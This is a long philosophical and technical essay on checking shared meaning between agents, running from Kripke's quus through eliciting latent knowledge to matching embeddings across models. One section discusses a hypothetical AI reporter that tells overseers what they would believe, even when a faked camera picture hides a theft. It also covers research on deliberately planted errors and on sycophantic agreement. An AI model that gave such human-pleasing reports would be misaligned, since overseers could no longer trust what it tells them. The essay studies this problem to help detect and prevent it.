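Davidson proposed a way to find causes in the present, without tracing a chain into the past, which he called triangulation. A child says "table" when she sees a table. Many events lead up to the word, including activity in her optic nerve. An adult in the room also responds to the table, and notices that the child responds to tables in much the same way each time. One line runs from the child to what prompts her response, and another runs from the adult to what prompts his. Davidson held that the child's word is about whatever lies where the two lines cross. That is the table, not her optic nerve,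 which plays no part in what the adult sees. The child also notices the adult's responses, and each can correct the other.

The watcher could do the same if the operator joined it at the lamp. They would change one thing at a time, such as the bulbs' colour, position or brightness, and see which changes altered what each of them said. Quine had compared what reached each person's senses, whereas Davidson compared responses to objects, since two people can see the same object even though their eyes never receive quite the same light.

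Triangulation works only if the cause is present and its differences are visible. It can't establish whom Luke means by "Peano", because Peano died in 1932, and two people looking at a river couldn't use it to tell whether the river contained H₂O or XYZ.

### The traveller who cannot tell

Suppose that secret agents move Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he wakes without noticing any difference. At first, his word "water" still refers to H₂O. After he has spent years drinking XYZ and discussing it with his new neighbours, the word seems to refer to XYZ. Philosophers call this change slow switching.

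| Oscar talks to a neighbour | Oscar's "water" | Neighbour's "water" | Same reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, before the move | H₂O | H₂O | yes |
| On Twin Earth, in the first week | H₂O | XYZ | no |
| On Twin Earth, after many years | XYZ | XYZ | yes |

The conversation could be word for word the same on all three occasions. If the causal theory is right, Oscar and his neighbour refer to different liquids in the first week and to the same one years later, but neither of them can tell. A chemist with samples from both planets could work it out, but Oscar can't do so by talking or by thinking about what he means.

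Tyler Burge argued that Oscar still knows what he is thinking. If he thinks "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet", he can't be wrong on either planet, because the thought he reports is part of the report. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, even philosophers who agree with Burge usually concede that Oscar cannot tell by reflection whether he is thinking about water or its twin. An agent checking for shared meaning needs to be able to tell such meanings apart, so Burge's argument doesn't help it.

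Paul Boghossian pressed the difficulty by arguing that Oscar forgets nothing, yet years later doesn't know that his earlier thoughts were about H₂O, so apparently he never knew. Some philosophers reply that the contents of his memories change with his surroundings, so he can lose knowledge without forgetting. Burge replies that memory preserves the old content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching*, philosophers also disagree over whether Oscar's new concept replaces the old one or he keeps both.

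If someone keeps both the old and new meanings of a word after a slow switch to Twin Earth, the word can change its reference in the middle of an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* discusses Boghossian's example of Peter, an opera lover who once saw Pavarotti swimming in a lake on Earth. Years after the switch, Peter hears Twin Pavarotti sing. He reasons that Pavarotti swam in that lake, that last night's singer was Pavarotti, and therefore that last night's singer swam in that lake. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is false because "Pavarotti" refers to a different man in each premise. Someone who checked only Peter's words would find no error in his reasoning.

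A common reply is that nobody gets moved between planets, so we can know what we mean without ruling it out, just as a driver can know she is looking at a barn without ruling out a painted barn front. That seems fair for "water", but less so for words whose meaning varies from group to group. An American who settles in London may gradually start using "endive" for a different plant without realising it. Peter Ludlow argued that such unnoticed switches are common, citing "pragmatism", which stands for different doctrines in different philosophical circles. A speaker could settle the first case by asking a greengrocer and the second by reading carefully.

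### Which cause counts

When a rider sees a horse and says "horse", the causes include the horse, the light from its near flank, the image in her eye, the breeder who raised it and the teacher who taught her the word. A causal theory needs a way to pick out which of these the word stands for. Triangulation eliminates some of them. A second rider does not share the image in the first one's eye, and if he stands on the other side of the horse, he doesn't see the same flank. But triangulation doesn't eliminate the breeder, who is a cause of what both riders say. And as with pointing, a single horse isn't enough to determine whether the word stands for horses, mares or large animals.

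Mistakes are another problem for defining a symbol's meaning by its causes. Suppose the rider sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". If the word stands for whatever causes her to use it, it stands for both horses and cows on dark nights, so her thought was true. By this reasoning nobody could misapply a word, and an agent that heard another call a cow a horse would always have to conclude that the two meant different things by "horse".

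Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe a widely held answer that appeals to function. Certain cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they did. Their function is to detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge has made an error. Learning can also give a response a function. If the rider's teacher praised her for saying "horse" at horses and corrected her when she said it at cows, the word's function is to mark horses, and she was wrong about the cow.

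A signal's function can differ from what usually triggers it. Prey animals may flee from harmless things far more often than from predators, because fleeing needlessly is less harmful than being caught. An observer who only counted what triggered their alarm calls might conclude that the calls meant wind in the grass. To find the calls' function, the observer would have to learn which effects kept them in use, and that again requires knowledge of the past.

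Even full knowledge of the past may leave several candidates for what a signal means. Frogs that snapped at flies survived, but almost every small dark moving thing in their ponds was a fly, and flies were food. Evolution would have favoured a detector of flies, small dark moving things or food equally well. Whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on which of these we take its detector to represent.

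The theory also has the odd consequence that a speaker with no past means nothing by its words. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact replica of him. It would greet his friends and talk as he did, and they would not notice the difference. But Davidson concluded that its words would have no meaning, because it had never learned them from anything.

### Whether language models' words refer

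This strengthens the case that the castaway's octopus can refer to things. Mandelkern and Linzen compare Luke with ants that happen to trace the sentence about Peano in the sand. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, because it has no connection with Peano. They argue that a language model is more like Luke, because it learned from text in which people used "Peano" as a name for Peano. The model's word may refer to him, even though the model has only encountered text. By the same argument, the octopus's "coconut" may refer to coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen don't regard this as proof. They think the answer depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word, and they find the usual reasons for saying it doesn't unconvincing.

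One of those reasons is Kripke's requirement about intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen think that any intention required is little more than a general intention to take part in the community's language. In 2025, *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* replied that a general intention can't settle whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. It argues that a model can't settle this either, since it encodes the letters as the same numbers in both cases. That last step is weak because, even if the initial numbers are the same, these models represent words according to their context, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, so "bat" can be represented differently near "cave" and near "cricket". It is harder to say whether anything inside a model amounts to an intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam also required speakers to intend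 to refer to the same stuff as others do, and calls for experiments on whether models can satisfy such conditions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's "vector grounding problem" is the related question of whether the vectors, or lists of numbers, with which a model computes are about anything in the world. To be about something, a state must carry information about it, and evolution, learning or training must have selected the state for doing so. A model's states can meet the first condition indirectly through text, much as people can refer to enriched uranium they have only heard about from others. For the second, they point to fine-tuning with human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If people prefer true answers, training keeps the states that help produce them because of how those states relate to the world. A system that has only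 learned to match pictures with captions fails the second condition, although it has processed many pictures.

In a reply titled *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023), Cojocariu objects that this training selects for language use that people judge to be good. A frog that misses flies goes hungry, whereas a model only loses a rater's approval, so its connection to the world comes from the raters. The worry is reasonable, because a rater who wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof will reward the model for doing the same. The training may therefore select for what raters believe rather than what is true.

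The objection is weaker against systems that learn by acting. In their 2026 blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem*, named after their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed to robot-control models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on a combination of images, language and movements. Some of these models' internal states survive training because they help the robot change its surroundings in the intended way.

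*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) takes a middle position. Things in the world shape what people do, which shapes their language, which shapes the training text and finally the model's numbers. Any reference a model achieves is therefore derived from human usage. *Technohybridism* (2026) examines whether models also influence human usage. People now read a great deal of model-written text, and if this changes how they use words, models may be altering the usage from which their reference derives.

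I think Mandelkern and Linzen are right that text with the right history can carry reference, but this makes shared reference easy to achieve. The octopus could refer to coconuts and still be unable to pick one out on a beach. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's internal states may track features of the world that match no human concept. Even if we knew that a model's words referred to the same things as ours, we would not know how the model would apply them.

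### The rectangle that COREF called a square

*Societal Grounding is Essential to Meaningful Language Use* (DeVault, Oved and Stone, 2006) examines a conversation between a person and COREF, a program that helps a user identify objects on a screen. The target was a solid red rectangle, which COREF described as a square. The user asked whether it meant a rectangle, and COREF said no. The user then said that there was no square. COREF did not address this and added that the square was solid.

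COREF classified a shape as square if it was a rectangle and

length/width ≤ 1 + ε,

where ε was a small allowance for errors of measurement. If ε were 0.1, for example, a shape 105 millimetres long and 100 wide would count as square.

COREF's rule failed to single out squares, it couldn't recognise them reliably, and it had never perceived one, because its programmers had entered the shapes by hand. DeVault and colleagues argue that none of these facts shows that COREF didn't mean *square*. A person who asks "Is that an elm?" still means *elm*, even if they can't describe or recognise elms and have never seen one.

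They argue instead that anyone who uses a public word commits to keeping their use in line with other people's. When the user said there was no square, COREF should have detected the conflict with its own classification and tried to resolve it. They sketch an improved version that asks whether the solid one is a square, is told that it isn't, and adjusts ε. Because the actual COREF did nothing, they conclude that it did not mean *square*, and they find it hard to say what its symbol meant, if anything.

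Their proposal suggests a useful test, contradicting the other agent to see whether its later usage changes. But the proposal seems too strict as a condition for meaning anything at all. A stubborn man who ignores every correction and keeps calling the rectangle a square is still saying something meaningful, though false. DeVault and colleagues could answer that he at least understood the correction, while COREF ignored any remark that didn't fit its task. But then COREF's failing was a lack of understanding rather than a lack of commitment.

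The theories give different verdicts on COREF's first remark:

| What fixes the meaning | What COREF's "square" stood for | "It's a square" was |
|---|---|---|
| COREF's own rule | rectangles within the tolerance | true |
| The history of the English word | squares | false |
| What the designers meant the rule to detect | presumably squares | false |
| That history and a commitment to resolve conflicts | nothing definite | neither |

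DeVault and colleagues leave the decision to experts, meaning anyone who has experience of a thing and whose usage others choose to rely on. The user in this conversation was right about the rectangle but had no special authority. If another user had called the same shape a square, the program would have had to decide whether the word had two meanings or one of the users was wrong. DeVault and colleagues don't settle how it should decide.

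Oscar could not discover the history of his word. COREF's designers could read all of its rule but still had to argue about which facts determined what it meant. The user could have solved a simpler problem by asking COREF whether to choose the solid one.

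## Checking that agreement extends to new cases

Even if COREF and its user had agreed about the next fifty shapes, the user could still have wondered about the fifty-first. Any check covers finitely many cases, but a word like "square" either applies or fails to apply to every possible shape. An agent checking for shared meaning therefore has to generalize from the cases it has tested to cases that nobody has tested.

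### The adder and the quadder

Kripke gave the best-known version of this problem in 1982, in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose that Jones has never added a number above 56. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" Jones has always meant a different operation, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

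If someone means "quadd" rather than "add" by "+", he should answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. An adder and a "quadder" give the same answer for all 57 × 57 = 3,249 pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, and different answers for every other pair. A watcher could expose this quadder by asking for 68 + 57, but another quadder might agree with the adder up to a thousand, and another up to a million. However many sums the watcher checks, infinitely many rules fit the answers so far and differ later.

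Kripke's sceptic goes further than the watcher. She grants Jones a perfect memory and full knowledge of his own mind and behaviour, then asks what fact makes it true that he meant addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) considers several candidates, including his past answers, which fit both rules. He might say he learned a general instruction, such as putting two heaps together and counting the result. But the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" to mean giving the answer 5 whenever one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it. She can also reinterpret any further instruction he gives for applying the first one, just as the watcher's questions about "ba" led only to more words.

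Jones might instead point to his dispositions, meaning what he would answer if asked. This fails for three reasons:

- His dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that he would die before he had read them, and a rule that departs from addition only for those numbers fits everything he would ever say.
- People are disposed to make mistakes. If Smith regularly forgets to carry, she will answer 28 to 19 + 19. We want to say that she is wrong, but if her dispositions determined what she meant, 28 would be the right answer.
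- A disposition settles how Jones will answer, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle how he should.

The sceptic asks what Jones meant in the past because the two of them need words with settled meanings to hold the conversation. But the same kinds of fact are available to Jones today as yesterday, so if nothing made him mean addition then, nothing does now. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable". It also applies to the watcher, which has been checking whether the operator's meaning matches its own. On the sceptic's argument, the watcher has no definite meaning for the operator to match.

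### Kripke's answer and its rivals

Kripke's solution, which he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, describes when other people may say that Jones means addition, instead of looking for a fact about Jones alone. They may say so if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially for simple sums, and if his mistakes look like slips, unlike the answer 5 to 68 + 57. Talking this way is useful because, for example, a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as he does.

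This is close to what the watcher does when it compares answers. But Boghossian and others object that "people may say so if his answers agree with theirs" is itself a rule, so the sceptic can ask what makes it this rule rather than one that will change next year. A community can correct Jones when he departs from its practice, but it has also given only finitely many answers, so its practice seems to leave open the sums that no member has ever done.

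Other philosophers have tried to find the fact that the sceptic asked for. Simon Blackburn suggested that Jones might be disposed to give the sum even for numbers he could never reach, just as a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though nobody could get it there intact. Boghossian replied that the glass could break there while remaining the same glass, but Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain he could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and that doesn't give him the potential to be world champion. Jared Warren proposed counting only the answers Jones would stably give when sober, rested and clear-headed. This excludes slips, but if Jones really meant some form of quus, then giving the sum would be his mistake, and it is hard to rule this out without assuming that he means addition.

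Lewis applied his idea of eligible meanings to this problem. Adding works the same way when the numbers get big, whereas quadding switches to doing something else, so addition is the better candidate for what Jones meant. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both real likenesses between things and mathematical functions. It would also be odd if Jones had to compare how natural different hypotheses are to know what he means by "plus".

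John McDowell thinks the puzzle arises from assuming that Jones must interpret a rule before he can follow it. On his view, someone trained in a practice applies the rule without interpreting it. Alexander Miller adds that Jones intends to keep to the standard for addition, and that this is a basic fact about him that nothing simpler explains. Kripke had already called such answers desperate, since they leave the basic state mysterious. Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain a little more by proposing that Jones is disposed to answer in a certain way and also takes his answers to be appropriate, without first needing to grasp a rule. Her critics respond that a pattern of appropriate answers fits more than one rule, just as a pattern of actual answers does.

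Lewis's reply is the most useful to the watcher, because it gives a reason to expect the operator to continue in the simpler way. McDowell or Miller may well be right that the operator means something definite, but the watcher would still have only a finite number of the operator's answers to judge by.

### What 52 tests can show

Suppose the watcher and the operator sort parcels by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a parcel is heavy, fragile or addressed abroad. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible kinds of parcel. Any set of these kinds could be the ones the word "ba" applies to, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for using it. The watcher tests 52 distinct kinds, and the two agents agree on all of them. "Ba" may or may not apply to each of the other 972 kinds, which leaves 2⁹⁷² rules that fit, or about 4 × 10²⁹². Exactly half of these rules apply "ba" to any given untested kind, so if the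 watcher considered every rule equally likely, it would have learned nothing about the untested kinds.

*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) makes the same point about learning from examples and names it after Kripke's quus. Its example is a function that turns the list [2, 3] into [3, 2]. The function may reverse every list, or it may reverse lists of two and leave longer ones unchanged.

The watcher can learn much more about how often the two agents disagree, provided that it picks the 52 kinds at random. Suppose they disagree on 56 of the 1,024 kinds. The sample will miss this only if all 56 happen to be among the 972 kinds that the watcher didn't pick. The probability is

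(972/1024) × (971/1023) × … × (917/969) ≈ 0.0497,

with one factor for each of the 56. If they disagree on more kinds, the probability is lower still. After a clean sample, the watcher can therefore conclude at 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most 55 kinds, or 5.4 per cent. This is close to the Wilson bound used in the audit of software agents.

The two results are compatible because the bound limits how many kinds the agents disagree on but not which ones. More than 10⁹⁰ rules fit the 52 answers and differ from the watcher's rule on no more than 55 kinds. The calculation requires no assumptions about how the operator thinks. A random sample doesn't tend to avoid the kinds on which the agents differ, so if there were many, it would probably have included at least one. If the watcher had tested only light parcels, the agents could still have disagreed about every heavy one.

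To identify the rule itself, the watcher has to assume something about it. If it may assume that "ba" depends on at most one of the ten features, only 22 rules are possible: "yes" when a given feature is present or "yes" when it is absent, for each feature, plus "always" and "never". Five well-chosen parcels are enough to tell all 22 apart. But the assumption rules out far more rules than the parcels do, and the parcels can't fully confirm it. The watcher can still check the rate of disagreement when it can't check the rule.

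### When the cases change

The bound applies only to cases from the same source as the sample. If the watcher had tested a quadder on random pairs of numbers from 0 to 56, it would have found no disagreement and been right about those pairs. If the two then add numbers from 0 to 99, they will disagree on 6,751 of the 10,000 pairs.

If the mix of parcels changes less, so that no kind becomes more than twice as common as it was, the rate of disagreement can at most double, and a bound of 5.4 per cent becomes 10.8 per cent. There is no such limit for kinds of parcel that never appeared before.

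Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to tests of language models. They note that an estimated rate carries over to new cases only if those cases have the same distribution as the tested ones, and that the sceptic can always ask why anyone should assume they do. In one experiment, they gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew longer under the same rule, accuracy fell. Qwen3-32B got 90 per cent of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 per cent with 35-digit numbers, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82 per cent to zero.

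This doesn't show that the models had learned a rival to addition. Most people would also make more mistakes with 35 digits, and Smith means addition even though she forgets to carry. A better reason for doubt is that Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. It evidently reached many of the other answers in some other way, or at least didn't write out the steps it had been told to follow. Whatever the explanation, testing the models on short sums would not have reliably predicted how they did on long ones.

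Sometimes an agent changes how it uses a symbol even though the cases stay the same. Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025 that words in some models' written reasoning had drifted from their ordinary use.

### Reporting the truth or what a person would believe

A rival rule is more worrying when it is as natural as the intended one. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical case of this, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a robber take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the trick in some way. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to get the system to report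 the trick.

The obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions. Developers train it on simple plans, where people are sure of the right answers. At least two kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. One, the direct translator, translates the predictor's results into human terms. The other, the human simulator, gives the answer a person watching the video would believe.

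| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture | diamond | no | yes |

Training includes only cases like the first two rows. The two reporters in effect use "the diamond is there" with different meanings, but they give the same answers wherever people can check. If the labelers make a mistake, the human simulator even scores better in training, because it reproduces the mistake.

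Christiano and colleagues set aside quus-like rivals, such as a reporter that is correct except in 2022, when it answers every question with "banana". They expect ordinary training methods to favour simpler rules. But reporting what a person would believe is also a natural rule, and it may be easier to learn than reporting the truth, so a preference for natural rules doesn't clearly help. Random sampling doesn't clearly help either, because it bounds disagreement only among cases that people can check, and the dangerous cases fall outside that set.

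### Attempts to separate the two reporters

Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator might exploit one of a hundred camera flaws that somebody could think of. An observer who thought of three other flaws would be fooled, so a reporter that copied the observer would give the wrong answer. A reporter that simulated a more thorough person, who checked all hundred flaws, would answer correctly, but it would still fail on a trick that no person could have thought of.

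In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* explains that several relied on the fact that a faked picture and a real one can look identical. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal calculations. The counterexample is a reporter that uses those calculations to pick at random one of the stories a person would find consistent with the video, which makes its answers vary without making them more honest. The organisers awarded 32 prizes for ideas that survived the counterexamples they had already listed, though they found new counterexamples to many of the winners too.

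These counterexamples show only that a method could fail, so researchers have also run experiments. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as whenever the name "Bob" appeared. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), they could often still recover the correct answer from the models' middle layers. That is encouraging, but the researchers had built in the errors and knew the right answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods under harder conditions, such as data in which another feature stood out more than truth. No method did reliably well, and combining methods helped only partly.

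Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried telling a model how reliable its evaluator was. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and it earned some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. In training, a label gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which was never below 50 per cent. When tested with a label of 0 per cent, the model accepted wrong answers 22 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for models trained without labels, but three of the nine runs failed to improve. The experiment also didn't cover the cases that matter most, where people can't easily check the answers. And the method depends on the model extending "suggestibility" to a value that was absent from training, which is a smaller version of the problem of extending agreement to new cases.

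Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose a human engineer correctly labels all the code in a training set as working or faulty, but would miss some subtler faults in other code. A model that reports the truth and a model that predicts the engineer's labels would both score perfectly in training. If the training method doesn't favour one over the other, it may produce either. The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, because every fully capable model will then predict the engineer's labels.

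The theorem is less conclusive than its title suggests, because it doesn't show that the dishonest model is likely. Real training methods make some models more likely than others, although nobody has shown that they reliably favour honest ones. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that examine the inside of a model. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers' questions refer unambiguously to things in a language the model shares, so they show that honest reporting would remain a problem even after the watcher had established that the symbols' meanings were shared.

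### Choosing which cases to test

An agent that can run only a few dozen tests should draw most of them at random from the cases it expects to meet, since only random tests can put a bound on how often the agents disagree. But random tests seldom find rare problems. A kind of case that makes up one in 1,000 will appear in a random sample of 52 about 5 per cent of the time. A quadder that departed from addition only when either number was 99 would pass 52 random sums of numbers from 0 to 99 about 35 per cent of the time.

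The agent should therefore use its remaining tests on unusual cases, such as the largest and smallest numbers, an empty list, or a parcel with every feature at once. A single sum involving 99 would expose that quadder. The agent should leave these results out of its estimate of the rate, because it didn't choose the cases at random.

If the agent can name a plausible rival rule, it should look for a case in which the two rules give different answers. If two moderators might take "high-risk" to mean either likely harm or grave harm, a post that risks grave but unlikely harm is a better test than a hundred ordinary posts. In the vault example, somebody could swap the diamond for a fake off camera and then question the reporter. One wrong answer would be strong evidence of a human simulator, though a right answer might come from a reporter that simulates a more suspicious human.

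## Comparing how the agents' concepts are organised inside

A watcher that could see how the reporter worked out its answers might not need to swap the diamond. Developers can record every number that passes through a program, and neuroscientists can record some of what goes on in a brain. These records could give the watcher evidence that doesn't depend on the words it is checking.

Raw records of the agents' inner states are hard to compare. Two programs that represent sentences as lists of numbers will usually produce very different lists for the same sentence, even if they differ only in the random numbers they started training with. Researchers therefore compare how each system's inner states relate to one another, for example whether its state for a dog is closer to the one for a cat than to the one for a parrot.

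### Matching concepts by their distances

Unsupervised alignment matches the items of two systems using only the relations among the items within each system, without labels for which item corresponds to which. Suppose a technician measures the distances between the watcher's states for three animals and gets 3 between dog and cat, 4 between cat and parrot, and 5 between dog and parrot. The operator also has three states, x, y and z. The distance from y to z is 3, from x to y 4, and from x to z 5. The cat is the only animal with distances of 3 and 4, and y is the only state with those distances, so y must be the operator's state for cat. By the same reasoning, z is its state for dog and x its state for parrot.

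For larger systems, a computer can search for the pairing π that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (d(i, j) − d′(π(i), π(j)))²

Here d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j in the first system, and d′(π(i), π(j)) is the distance between their partners in the second. The sum runs over every pair of items and is zero when all the distances match. The Gromov–Wasserstein method generalises this by letting an item divide its weight among several partners, which helps when the two systems have different numbers of items. If T(i, k) is the weight that item i gives to item k, the method minimises

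Σ (d(i, j) − d′(k, l))² T(i, k) T(j, l)

over all i, j, k and l, while keeping each item's total weight fixed.

The table gives the first sum for all six pairings of the animals. The second column uses the distances above. In the third column, the cat is 3 from both the dog and the parrot, which are 5 apart, and the operator's y is also 3 from both x and z. In the last column, every distance is 4.

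| Partners of dog, cat and parrot | Distances 3, 4, 5 | Distances 3, 3, 5 | All distances 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z, y, x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x, y, z | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y, z, x | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| y, x, z | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| x, z, y | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| z, x, y | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With distances of 3, 4 and 5 there is one perfect match. With 3, 3 and 5 there are two, because the dog and the parrot can be swapped, and with three equal distances there are six. If a perfect match exists, the number of perfect matches equals the number of ways to rearrange one system's items without changing any of its distances, counting the arrangement that leaves every item in place. This is because following one perfect match from the watcher to the operator and a different one back rearranges the watcher's own items while preserving every distance. Like the two square roots of −1 in algebra, items related by such a symmetry are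 interchangeable, so the structure doesn't determine which match is right.

After matching the states, the technician can look at which words go with them. If the operator says "dog" in state y, it uses "dog" where the watcher uses "cat". The words played no part in the matching, so this check doesn't assume what it is meant to establish. It does depend on measuring the right kind of distance, because, as Newman's objection showed, a correspondence means little if any relation can be used to define it.

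### Removing the symmetry

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, tested how much symmetry matters when a system has to learn the match for itself. They trained small neural networks to do arithmetic in two invented languages that shared no symbols. The arithmetic used the numbers 0 to 112 and wrapped around, so that 112 + 1 = 0. Nothing in the training linked a number in one language to the same number in the other.

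Addition on a clock has many symmetries, which are ways to relabel the numbers that keep every sum correct. On a clock with five numbers, doubling every number turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 2 + 4 = 1, which is also true. With 113 numbers, there are 12,656 such relabellings, given that these networks store input numbers separately from answers. Subtraction fixes the label for the answer zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Asking for the larger of two numbers fixes every label, because only one labelling keeps all the numbers in order.

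For each number, the researchers compared the network's inner state when it gave that number as its answer in one language with its state when it gave the same answer in the other. A similarity of 1 means the two states point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the network learned | Relabellings that keep every equation true | Average similarity, all numbers | Similarity, zero only |
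|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | −0.008 | 0.907 |
| Addition and subtraction | 112 | 0.039 | 0.792 |
| Addition and the larger of two | 1 | 0.843 | 0.875 |

The pattern closely follows the mathematics. Teaching addition a second time, as a separate task, made no difference, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The networks that learned only addition also show that an overall comparison can mislead. Their two languages used almost the same region of the network's inner space, with an overlap of 0.944 out of 1, compared with 0.211 for random regions. But the individual numbers didn't correspond between the languages. Someone who measured only the overlap might have concluded that the languages shared their concepts.

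The mismatch affected whether a classifier trained in one language worked in the other. Riemenschneider and Frank tested this with a classifier that recognised sums that came to zero. In the other language, it was right 49 per cent of the time after addition alone, no better than guessing, and 81 per cent after addition and subtraction. For sums that came to one, a value that subtraction doesn't uniquely identify, accuracy was only 52 per cent after addition and subtraction.

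Removing the symmetry doesn't guarantee a good match. When Riemenschneider and Frank read answers given in one language through the other's vocabulary, even the networks that had learned to pick the larger number gave the right answer only 12.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent by chance. Both languages were also inside one network, whereas the watcher and the operator have separate internals.

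### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) matched text models that had learned separately. These models, used in search engines and similar software, turn each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Different models' embeddings are incompatible, but their method, vec2vec, learns to translate one model's embeddings into another's without ever seeing the same passage embedded by both models.

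1. It takes embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a different million from the other.
2. Small networks convert both sets into a common format, and from there into either model's own format.
3. Other networks try to tell the converted embeddings from genuine ones, and the converters learn to fool them.
4. The converters also incur a penalty if an embedding changes when they translate it there and back, or if translation changes how similar two passages are.

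Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by checking whether it was closer to the other model's embedding of the same passage than to that model's embeddings of 8,191 other passages. For models with unrelated designs, this held for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, depending on the pair. Untranslated embeddings scored about zero. When the researchers trained one pair without the penalty for changing the similarities between passages, its score fell from 91 per cent to zero, so these similarities were evidently essential to the translation.

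The translations preserved content as well as position. The researchers translated embeddings of 50 company emails and used an existing tool to reconstruct text from the results. For some pairs of models, a language model acting as judge found that as many as 80 per cent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email.

The method often failed under harder conditions. On medical records, which differ greatly from the Wikipedia passages used in training, scores for unrelated models ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translating to or from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions together, gave scores from 0 to 72 per cent. One pair of models scored 1 per cent when only 10,000 embeddings from one of them were used. Training was also unreliable. In a test with a fixed training time, 14 of 15 runs between related models reached 80 per cent, but only 3 of 15 runs between unrelated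 models did.

Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs. A watcher with no matching passages couldn't calculate these scores, so it would need another way to recognise a good run. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, partly solves this with a simpler method. It sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and pairs the clusters by comparing their similarities, much as the technician paired the animals. It tries this 30 times and keeps the pairing that fits best, which requires no labels. It repeats the whole process with fresh clusters to get many rough landmarks, then uses them to work out a rotation that carries one model's embeddings onto the other's. For the same pairs of models, it scored 96 to 100 per cent and took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

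Clustering seems to matter because matching thousands of items directly is very hard. Jha and colleagues tried Gromov–Wasserstein matching on two unrelated models' embeddings of the same 8,192 passages. It paired almost none of them correctly, even though the task should have been easier than vec2vec's. Failing to find a match between two systems therefore doesn't show that they lack a common structure.

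These results are good evidence that concepts can be matched without words. But all the models had learned from text, and the passages from each pair came from the same source, so the models had more in common than Bob and his extraterrestrial do.

### Whether different systems converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If that is right, there should usually be a match between the internal representations of capable systems, even very different ones.

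Part of the evidence came from a test on 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the test took the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted the items that appeared in both lists. This overlap grew as the language models became more capable.

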